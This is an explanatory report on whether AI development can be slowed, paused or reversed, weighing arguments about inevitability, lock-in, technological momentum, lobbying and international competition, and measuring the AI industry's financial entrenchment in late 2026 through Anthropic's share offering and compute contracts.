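# Can AI development be slowed or reversed against entrenched industry interests?

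## What is being claimed when people say AI cannot be stopped?

In this debate, AI development mostly means building general-purpose AI, which is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code or make images. Older programs did a single job. Governments, voters and the companies themselves now argue over whether to slow this work, and a common reply is that nobody can. This can mean that a particular future is coming whatever anyone does, or only that the technology will not go away. Evidence that a technology will last does not show what people will do with it.

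The argument centres on frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. A model learns through training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, each time it makes a mistake on an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a second that refines the result for particular uses. Compute is the computing power that such chips supply, both for training a model and for running it afterwards. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of frontier developers small.

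The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it. The developer cannot recall the copies. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### Two essays on inevitability

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024), a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, argues that talk of inevitability misleads people. He treats it as the newest version of technological determinism, the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them. Promoters tell firms that those without AI will fall behind, but he answers that AI had had almost no economic impact by mid-2024. They also tell universities that students need AI, and he answers that it is killing the college essay, one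 of the better tools for teaching people to think. He finds AI's record in medicine mixed, with real promise in protein research but failed predictions of which COVID-19 cases would turn severe. He finds the military argument compelling because rivals are building autonomous weapons, but worries that it distracts from the option of agreeing on limits with those rivals.

His two general points matter more. AI companies depend on adoption, so they gain when people believe it is unavoidable. And smartphones could be restricted even after they had come to seem a fact of life. School districts across the United States started to ban them after evidence emerged of harm to teenagers.

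The economic point has not held up well. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, acknowledges in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters, which would be odd if its customers were getting nothing. The smartphone example holds up better, but it shows only a limited reversal. School districts removed phones from classrooms, but the phones and the companies that make them still exist.

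Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, give about the strongest defence of inevitability in print. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those are in place somebody soon takes the next step. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium on different continents in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The three authors also argue that restraint works when a technology has good substitutes. Societies could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did much the same job, but nothing else did what nuclear weapons do, and many countries built them. They think AI resembles the weapons, because a country that declined it would fall behind. They also expect systems that replace workers to outcompete tools that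 merely help them, because a tool still needs a person to use it. They conclude that the automation of virtually all jobs is coming.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He observes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, so a useful invention can be known and still go unused. He also cites renewable energy, which governments and investors paid for long before it could compete with coal. But Barnett and colleagues say a technology is impossible to forgo only when it gives its owner a quick and overwhelming advantage, and neither of Drago's examples does. His better point is that they narrow their claim to such technologies only partway through, after first applying it to the whole course of civilisation.

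The founders of Mechanize, who make this argument, have a stake in it because their company exists to automate the economy. Fortune noted that the company measured its market on its website by adding up the world's wages. Eisikovits's advice to look at who is making the claim therefore applies. But a participant in the discussion under *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, thought the founders had held similar views well before they started the company, and a motive does not make an argument false.

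### Four claims that come apart

Separating four claims resolves much of this dispute, or at least narrows it. The inevitability claim is that a particular AI future, such as machines doing all work, will come whatever anyone chooses. The persistence claim is weaker and combines two claims, that people will continue to have and use AI technology and that an industry will continue to build and sell it. The fixed-pace claim is that no company, government or public can change how fast capabilities improve.

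If the AI industry survives, so does the technology, because companies cannot sell AI that no longer exists. But the technology could survive without the industry, because hobbyists could keep running open-weight models after every developer had closed. For a predicted AI future to be inevitable, the technology must last until that future arrives, but a state laboratory could build it instead of a company. A fixed pace of development nearly implies inevitability, because whatever lies further along the present path will then arrive on schedule unless progress runs out by itself. Inevitability does not imply a fixed pace, however. Barnett and colleagues, who defend inevitability, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable". They also recommend speeding up automation, which would be pointless if the pace could not change.

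Even if a technology and its industry persist, universal adoption is not inevitable and the pace of development is not fixed. Aaron Thierry (2026) gives two examples in a social-media thread, though a thread is a thin source for history. Genetically modified crops dominate American farms, but regulation and public opposition kept them marginal in Europe. The technology and the companies survived, but the seeds did not spread to every farm. The supersonic airliner shows that the pace can change. Congress cut its funding in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned supersonic flight over land, a ban it is only now easing. Aircraft makers kept selling slower planes.

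Barnett and colleagues can answer that farmers had ordinary seed and passengers had ordinary jets, so restraint meant giving up little. The examples prove that one claim can be true while another is false, but they leave open whether this is so for AI. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because they have no substitute. Thierry recalls that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The weapons have persisted, but even today only nine countries have them.

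In popular writing, the four claims usually appear together. Nicholas Woode-Smith's essay for the Rational Standard, *AI is Inevitable*, moves from saying AI is "here to stay" to calling its rise inevitable, and ends by declaring that the future "can't be regulated", although it accepts a few paragraphs earlier that some targeted regulation has its place. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, traces a similar shift from an Nvidia executive's remark that the genie "is already out of the bottle" to Senator Richard Blumenthal's view that attempts to pause AI are unfeasible. The executive's remark was about published algorithms. It supports the claim that the technology will persist, but has little bearing on whether a legislature could slow the next generation of models, which needs chips as well as algorithms.

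### Slowing, pacing, pausing, stopping, reversing

Slowing, the broadest of these words, covers any fall in the rate at which capabilities improve, including unintended falls such as those caused by a chip shortage. Pacing means that developers or governments deliberately limit the rate without halting development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) uses the word to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, and says explicitly that training would continue. A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable models, and stopping is a halt with no planned end. In both cases, people can keep using the models they have. Reversal is a lasting reduction in the capabilities that exist or are in use. It is by far the hardest, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but not from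 other people's.

A hypothetical example shows how a pause, pacing, a stop and reversal differ. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every six months, so that it grows sixteenfold in two years. With a six-month pause, after which the old rate resumes, it would grow eightfold. Pacing that stretched the doubling time to a year would limit growth to fourfold without ever halting training. A stop after the first year would also limit growth to fourfold, and the measure would still be at that level ten years later. Only reversal would lower it. In this example, long-running pacing delays capabilities more than a short pause does, although a "pause" sounds more drastic.

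People also disagree about when a halt should begin. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a statement in which staff asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI in case that becomes necessary. They were not yet asking for a slowdown. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, takes a similar position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches the smartest humans at essentially everything. He calls building it a choice, doubts that a pause is feasible or warranted yet, and wants agreement now on the warning signs that would trigger one. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US replied beneath his essay that calling a pause unrealistic helps make it unrealistic.

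Another reply there, from Carl Shulman, shows how easily "cannot" gets confused with "should not". Shulman accepts that the American and Chinese governments could restrain their own companies. He objects that a pause by the United States alone would narrow its lead and leave less slack for safety work when it matters. He is arguing against one kind of pause, and he assumes that it could happen. Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025) criticises the opposite confusion, of "can" with "will". People conclude that an AI-enabled future is inevitable because it is possible, it argues, and never ask whether they want it.

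### What would count as evidence against each claim

The inevitability claim can be tested only if it specifies a definite outcome and some condition for its arrival. Drago thinks Mechanize's version fails here, because any technology that people could have built but didn't can be said in hindsight to have lacked a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues grant that human cloning, for example, looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that its benefits would take many decades to appear, so one generation of restraint proves little. That is reasonable, but it delays the test for a very long time. A fairer test would specify the size of the advantage beforehand. If full automation became feasible and cheap, and rival countries declined to use it for decades while knowing what they were giving up, that would be strong evidence against the claim. It would also count against the claim if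 people working with AI continued to outperform AI working alone.

AI technology would disappear only if people lost the knowledge as well as the machines, so a fall in use would not be enough. Technologies have been lost this way before. Drago mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe disappeared for nearly two millennia. The same is unlikely to happen to AI, because published model weights are stored on a great many private computers. The claim that the AI industry will persist would be false only if paid AI disappeared for good, for instance because free models left nothing to charge for. It would still be true if one developer went bankrupt, or if the industry crashed and new owners sold the same services.

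A single clear case of a decision that delayed some capability, with no rival filling the gap, would refute the fixed-pace claim. Such a case is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened without the decision. Decisions that sped AI up would also count against the claim. Drago lists Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind most current models, which he says was not the profitable choice, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which he says most people inside the company did not expect to succeed. If he is right, different choices would have meant slower progress, but that doesn't show that anyone can now slow a race among many rich companies. Bengio and colleagues give some reason to think it is possible, noting that the first stage of training is particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute. But they also describe distillation, in which a developer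 trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, and which lets others follow the leaders cheaply.

### Who accepts what

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global halt to superintelligence; the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on AI's present harms. They conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless their own remedy prevails. One text per camp is a small sample, and "fixed" is too strong a word. MIRI warns that disaster is nearly certain unless governments act. That forecast is conditional, and anyone who makes it to get governments to act must believe the outcome is still open.

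Lucy Suchman, in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 10*, raises a related objection to those who want society to adapt. She argues that a duty to adapt already implies that AI is inevitable and beyond democratic decision. They can reply that their position only requires that AI will persist. Upadhyaya (2026), in *AI*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, argues that incentives make development impossible to stop, but that states can still steer it by requiring safety testing and limiting use in sensitive areas.

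Few of these writers address all four claims, so several of the answers below follow from what they recommend.

| Position | A particular future is inevitable | The technology will persist | The industry will persist | The pace cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (MIRI) | No, though disaster is likely if nobody acts | Yes, short of superintelligence | Not in its present form | No |
| Pacing (Amodei) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
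| Adaptation (Upadhyaya) | Large changes yes, their form no | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes, because rivals will not slow |
| Critics who deny inevitability (Eisikovits, Karpf) | No | Usually yes | Depends on law and money | No |
| Acceleration (Barnett and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Views within each camp vary more than its row shows. Some advocates of a ban want far more than a halt to superintelligence. Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026), for example, objects to handing finance, medicine and farming to algorithms at all. Among the critics, Karpf expects regulation to reward some uses of AI and punish others, whereas *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025) calls the technology "irredeemably harmful" and looks for ways to resist it outright. Some people who believe AI's advance is inevitable do not welcome it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply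 to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, takes seriously the argument that technology shapes society, but complains that Mechanize argues for a good outcome in only a paragraph and a half, without evidence.

Almost nobody in the table needs to claim that the pace of AI development is fixed, and the claim fits worst with the accelerationist position. In his manifesto, Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to progress, but he would have little reason to object to it if it could not slow anything.

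## Why do established technologies and industries resist change?

People may be free to change the pace of AI development but still find it hard to do. Entrenchment is the degree to which money, infrastructure, habits and political ties make an industry difficult to change or remove. Scholars have traced it to the benefits users get from choosing what others chose, the tendency of large technical systems to keep developing in the same direction, the political influence of business, and rivalry between companies and states. Each of these obstacles can be overcome under different conditions.

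### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when people keep choosing an option because so many others already use it, even if another would have been better. The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and the published version followed in 1989.

The model assumes increasing returns, which means a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. Makers learn to improve it, and users find more people and equipment that work with it. In the model, people replace their worn-out machines one at a time, in random order. Each must choose technology A or technology B and keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B.

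Suppose that buyers who prefer technology B value it 10 units above technology A when neither has any users, and that each existing user adds r units to a technology's value. These buyers will choose A once it leads by more than 10/r users, which is 20 users if r is 0.5. For example, one such buyer might value A at 40 units and B at 50 before counting users. With 30 users on A and 20 on B, A is worth 55 and B is worth 60, so the buyer picks B. If A has 45 users instead, it is worth 62.5, and the buyer picks A. From then on every buyer picks A, so its lead can only grow.

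Before that point the lead changes at random, like a running count of heads minus tails. If people who prefer A also favour it by 10 units, each technology has an even chance of winning, and one wins after about 400 adopters on average. A head start of ten users raises A's chance to about three in four. Small early accidents can therefore decide which technology wins, and even someone who knew everyone's preferences could not predict the winner.

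*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) stresses that modest taxes and subsidies stop working as A's lead grows, and the arithmetic also shows why. When A leads by 22, a subsidy of just over one unit brings B's natural customers back. When A leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 40 units to win back those customers and 60 to win over people who prefer A. With a subsidy of 50, each group would again choose the technology it naturally prefers, but A's lead would not shrink on average.

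Lock-in fails if the gains from extra users run out early. If those gains were capped at 8 units in this example, people who prefer B would never switch, and both technologies would survive. Lock-in also fails if growth raises costs. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. Shortages of chips or electricity could also make AI more expensive as it grows. Two technologies can also share a market if they suit different jobs. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did so until the 1920s because they handled different grades of cotton.

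The best-known historical case is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, names three conditions that produced lock-in: the parts of the system had to fit together, costs fell as more people used the same system, and investments were hard to undo. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers built it around QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the layout was becoming the standard, although newer machines no longer needed it to stop their type from jamming. Retraining typists cost more than changing keyboards, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. If AI follows this pattern, the skills and routines that people build around it may make it harder to replace than the hardware does.

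Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists have confused harmless path dependence with the harmful kind. People always live with the results of old investments, and they often regret choices that nobody could have known to be wrong, but neither fact shows that markets fail. To show that, a critic must find a better option that people knew about and could feasibly have reached, but did not get. Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare, because the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the money once it has spread.

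The keyboard evidence partly supports them. David relied on a US Navy experiment in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. According to Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent, still too little to justify retraining everyone. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) also cites laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whose participants never stayed with the inferior product, though unlike typists they had not spent years learning to use it.

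British coal wagons are a better example of costly lock-in. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. The small wagons survived until after the Second World War because collieries and others owned many of them, the law obliged railways to carry them or compensate their owners, and the savings would have come only after most of them were gone. Private bargaining had failed for decades to replace them, but the change came quickly once the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

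Nuclear power resembles AI more closely, because governments chose its main design during an international race. Puffert summarises Robin Cowan's argument that the light-water reactor, adapted from submarines, spread because Cold War governments wanted to show quick results. Experience with it then made it the sensible choice for the next plant, although other designs might have turned out better if they had received the same effort.

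These cases concern which version of a technology wins. In Arthur's model, buyers must choose A or B, so it better explains why one kind of AI might shut out another than why a society could not use less AI. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection also applies more strongly to AI than to keyboards, because companies own the leading models and a rich company can pay to overcome a rival's early lead.

### Momentum

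Arthur's model includes buyers but no engineers, banks or ministries. The historian Thomas Hughes studied systems that include all of these. FreedomLab's *Technological momentum* summarises his conclusion that people can shape an emerging system fairly easily, but that a mature one becomes almost inert and resists deliberate control. Hughes called this resistance "momentum". A large system has mass in its machines, organisations and trained people, and those people have reasons to keep it moving in the same direction.

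London's early electricity supply shows that a legislature can hold back a young technology, although the public may pay for it. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes greater London early in the twentieth century, with 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. Chicago had one consolidated system and cheap power. British engineers were just as capable and could buy the same equipment. The difference came from Parliament, whose laws from 1882 onwards kept supply within old local boundaries so that local governments could regulate the companies or buy them. As a result, electricity was expensive and Londoners used little of it.

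At the mature stage, companies mostly refine what they already have. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes says that large corporations tend to preside over technologies with high momentum, and that many inventors at General Motors made only minor adjustments to the car. Hughes's earlier research on the German chemical industry provides a more troubling example. BASF mastered high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia, then looked for other uses for its plants and expertise, including making petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with oil, and by 1933 BASF's successor, IG Farben, was seeking support from the new Nazi government, which became the customer it needed.

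Hughes (1994), in *Technological momentum*, argues that a mature system can change direction despite its momentum when pressure reaches many of its parts. American carmakers turned to smaller and cleaner cars in the 1970s after petrol prices rose, buyers chose imports, and environmental campaigners helped win new pollution and mileage standards.

Hughes's idea of momentum is easy to misuse, because anyone can say afterwards that a system which changed had too little of it. A fair test would measure the specialised equipment, trained staff and committed suppliers before a government tried to change course. AI's momentum is also hard to judge, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 but the chip factories, data centres and power grids behind it belong to much older industries. How much momentum AI already has matters for the timing of rules, since David Collingridge and Langdon Winner both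 warned that early choices about a technology become hard to undo.

### Lobbying and dependence

Lock-in and momentum can protect an industry even if nobody defends it, but most large industries also have organised defenders. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why such groups often defeat a much larger public. A favourable law benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. A member will pay for the whole effort alone only if their share of the benefit exceeds the cost.

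Suppose a rule would cost five equal companies $500 million in total and save 100 million people $10 each, or $1 billion in total. A campaign for or against it costs $20 million. Each company would lose $100 million under the rule, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign against it. A citizen who would gain $10 has little reason to spend even an afternoon campaigning for it. The rule could therefore fail even though the public would gain twice what the companies would lose.

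Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson's explanation was that successful ones offer members something extra, such as insurance or a trade journal, or make membership compulsory, as some unions do. The political scientist James Q. Wilson added in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a skilled campaigner can mobilise a scattered public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s. Some of AI's harms also fall heavily on a few people. An illustrator who loses commissions or a family living beside a data centre has a lot at stake, and on Olson's reasoning such people should organise before the general public does.

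Structural power is the influence a business has over government, without any lobbying, because jobs, growth and investment depend on it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments in market economies can forbid companies to do things but generally cannot order them to invest. Voters blame governments for unemployment, so officials consider what will keep companies investing before any company makes a threat. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment for unwelcome reforms is automatic, as many managers cut back for ordinary commercial reasons and the economy suffers without any conspiracy. Even an official who wants only to protect jobs may back down, which distinguishes structural power from regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of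 the public.

Business sometimes loses despite its structural power. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), David Vogel pointed out that American companies lost a long series of fights over pollution, consumer protection and workplace safety from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. He argued that people demand more of business when they take prosperity for granted. The sociologist Fred Block had argued in 1977 that officials also gain freedom during wars and deep depressions, when business confidence matters less to them. Structural power therefore seems strongest between these extremes, when growth looks valuable but fragile.

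A company's structural power comes from spending it has not yet made and can still withhold. A developer cannot easily move a finished data centre abroad, so its threat to leave mostly concerns the next one. Past spending has a different effect, which is to make the industry costly to replace.

### Competition

Rivalry can limit a government's choices even if it has no domestic industry to fear. Most scholars of technology resist such claims because they sound like technological determinism. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders on these grounds for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans. The political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested how to reconcile the two views in *On Technological Determinism* (2015).

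Dafoe's answer depends on scale. A historian who studies one laboratory for a year will see people making choices, while one who studies the whole world over a century will mainly see which choices survived. A single company, town or country can refuse a technology. But if the technology makes its users richer or stronger in war, those who refuse may lose customers, influence or territory, or copy their rivals to avoid such losses. Over time, the arrangements that remain are mostly those that compete well, even if nobody intended this.

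A country's freedom to decline a technology depends on how large an advantage the technology gives. Two countries might start with equally large economies. If one declines a technology and grows by 2 per cent a year while the other adopts it and grows by 3 per cent, the first economy will be half the size of the second after about 70 years. That is a serious loss, but the country has decades to reconsider. If the rival grows by 10 per cent, the same gap opens in about nine years. Barnett and colleagues assume something closer to the 10 per cent case when they call AI impossible to forgo.

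Selection weakens when serious rivals are few or far away. Japan let its gunmaking dwindle during two centuries of peace and near isolation under the Tokugawa shoguns, but this became dangerous after American warships arrived in 1853. Selection also weakens when the same enforced rule binds every important competitor, because nobody falls behind by obeying it. Governments routinely enforce such rules within their borders. A safety law changes which companies survive, since those that ignore it pay fines or lose the right to sell. No authority can impose such a law on all countries, so Dafoe's argument applies most strongly to competition between them.

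### What these explanations predict for AI

Each explanation leads to a different expectation about a rule that limits AI, and about what would happen if investors stopped funding the industry.

| Explanation | Effect on a rule | If investment stopped | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Slows it while users retrain and replace connected software | Weakens slowly, because habits and skills remain | Customers change suppliers or give up AI cheaply |
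| Momentum | Slows it and turns it into minor adjustments | Growth ends first, while equipment and expertise remain | One narrow rule quickly redirects a mature industry |
| Concentrated gains | Can defeat it before it becomes law | Weakens as lobbying money runs out | Scattered voters regularly beat united companies |
| Structural power | Can defeat it without lobbying | Weakens most, though perhaps not at first | Governments impose costly rules while growth depends on AI and looks fragile |
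| Competitive selection | Can defeat a rule that binds only some rivals | Weakens only if all serious rivals stop | Those who hold back keep their customers and security for many years |

In the first months after a crash, the AI industry's structural power might grow, because worried officials might offer companies more help than before to save jobs and revive investment. Their reasons for protecting the industry would fade only if investment did not return and workers found other jobs. Lobbying driven by concentrated gains could also continue for a while, since companies close to failure may spend their last money fighting a rule that could put them out of business.

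The obstacles also reinforce one another. A company whose customers cannot easily leave has steadier profits to spend on lobbying, and officials who fear a foreign rival are easier to persuade. When a rule fails, it is therefore hard to tell which obstacle was responsible. Cases in which one obstacle is missing are more informative. A country without a frontier developer has less AI investment to lose, but it still has foreign rivals. If such countries consistently adopted much stricter rules than the United States, lobbying and structural power would probably explain more of the American reluctance to regulate than international competition does.

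## How entrenched is the AI industry in late 2026?

Investors, workers, customers and governments would all lose something if the AI industry shrank, but some could leave it much more easily than others. No single figure measures how entrenched the industry is. The most detailed financial evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts and contracts before it became the first major AI laboratory to sell shares to the public. Its contracts show who depends on whom, although one fast-growing company cannot represent the whole industry.

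### Capital

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. This raised about $81 billion, more than any previous initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public). According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion, and the chip designer Nvidia $3.6 trillion.

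Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation is the price of one share multiplied by about 18 billion shares, not the amount invested in the company. The offering covered only about 5 per cent of the shares. The valuation equals roughly 26 years of revenue at the current rate, so it mostly reflects profits that investors expect later. Those expectations change quickly. Fortune reported in December that the shares had fallen below $83 within a week, and that by 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above that price.

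The new shareholders also have little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders who want faster growth therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters, though they can sell their shares.

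Anthropic's contracts for compute bind it more tightly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that the company signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In a filing of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments for purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The stated commitments exclude a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

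These contracts grew quickly. By the end of May, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX, which develops competing AI models, $1.25 billion a month through 2029, SiliconANGLE reported. That comes to a little over $50 billion. By November, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, Amazon and Oracle were each worth more than $100 billion, and leases with Google and the chip company Broadcom made up nearly a third of all its commitments, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

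Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for capacity, whether or not it uses it. But Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, so if a supplier finishes a data centre a year late, Anthropic pays for it a year later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital "bets on speed" and prevents the companies from slowing down. The contracts force Anthropic to find revenue, but not to train better models, because it could also earn more by selling its existing models to more customers. The argument is stronger if customers leave whenever a rival releases something better, because a company that slows down alone would then lose the revenue it needs to pay its suppliers.

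The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, own most of the data centres and borrow heavily to build them. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that the Bank puts their total debts and other commitments above $4 trillion. That sum includes loans, leases, guarantees and promised purchases, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) notes that it does not measure losses. Adding Anthropic's $900 billion to it would count some of the same data centres twice.

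The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier funds a customer who then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon, for example, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and sells it computing power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes an Amazon credit line, more of which becomes available as Amazon delivers more computing power. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found other compute suppliers among Anthropic's shareholders and lenders.

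Circular financing entrenches the industry because each supplier has a reason to keep its customer in business. It also makes the industry more fragile. If Anthropic's sales fell short of expectations, Amazon could lose a large customer and part of its investment at the same time. The Bank is concerned that such links make trouble in one place more likely to spread to others.

### The wider economy

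The Bank of England also credits AI investment with supporting global growth. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios reported in November that business investment in AI had helped push that estimate up. As early as September 2025, Deutsche Bank warned that the United States might already have been in recession without the technology industry's AI spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.

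Such comparisons remove AI spending but change nothing else, which exaggerates how much growth depends on it. Without the boom, some of the money would have gone elsewhere. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be raising interest rates worldwide, which makes other investment more expensive, and the labour economist Ron Hetrick told the Bulletin that the boom had starved other industries for three years. American companies also import many of their chips, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate national output. A gradual slowdown would therefore reduce growth by less than the comparisons imply, though a sudden stop would reduce it by more because other investment takes time to recover.

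Construction jobs give local politicians a more visible reason to protect the industry. Goldman Sachs estimates that data-centre construction has raised employment 319,000 jobs above trend, Fortune reported in December. That is about 0.2 per cent of American jobs, but it matters much more where companies are building. Most of these jobs end when construction does, so they give politicians more reason to welcome new data centres than to protect existing ones.

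Many households own part of the industry, often without having chosen to. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 62 per cent of Americans reported owning shares. According to the Bulletin, the 20 largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made up 52 per cent of its value, and AI-related companies dominated the top ten. A pension fund that follows the index must hold those companies whatever its managers think of AI. Anthropic was not yet in the index when it began trading, so its shares reached households more directly. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company had set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for individual investors.

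A large fall in AI shares does not always become a financial crisis. In one week of November 2026, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value, but the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets, and prices partly recovered afterwards. A deeper or longer fall might still cause a crisis. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, has estimated that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash in 2000 would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth, which officials have good reason to fear.

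Electricity companies also have money at stake. The Bulletin reports that American utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, largely to meet demand from data centres, and that they recover much of the cost from ordinary customers. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that much of the local equipment would be unnecessary if many data centres closed. Long-distance power lines would still be useful. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved separate rates for very large users, and some charge data centres a fee for leaving early. These rules reduce the public's losses if the industry shrinks, which makes it easier for officials to let it shrink.

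### Users

More than a billion people now use AI, and more than 60 per cent of American AI users say they use it for work. Emarketer, a market research company, forecast that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Google's Gemini and 5.4 per cent Anthropic's Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. These shares overlap because many people use more than one chatbot, and those people can easily drop one.

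Evidence about companies' use of AI has changed quickly. In 2025, the Bulletin cited census data showing that AI use by large American companies had stopped growing or begun to fall, and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 95 per cent of companies got no return from their trials. Since then, Anthropic's quarterly revenue has risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, but that figure does not show how many of them are only experimenting.

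Many of Anthropic's contracts let business customers cut their use or cancel with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). As of June 2026, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who sign multiyear contracts and commit to a minimum amount. If many accept, switching will become harder.

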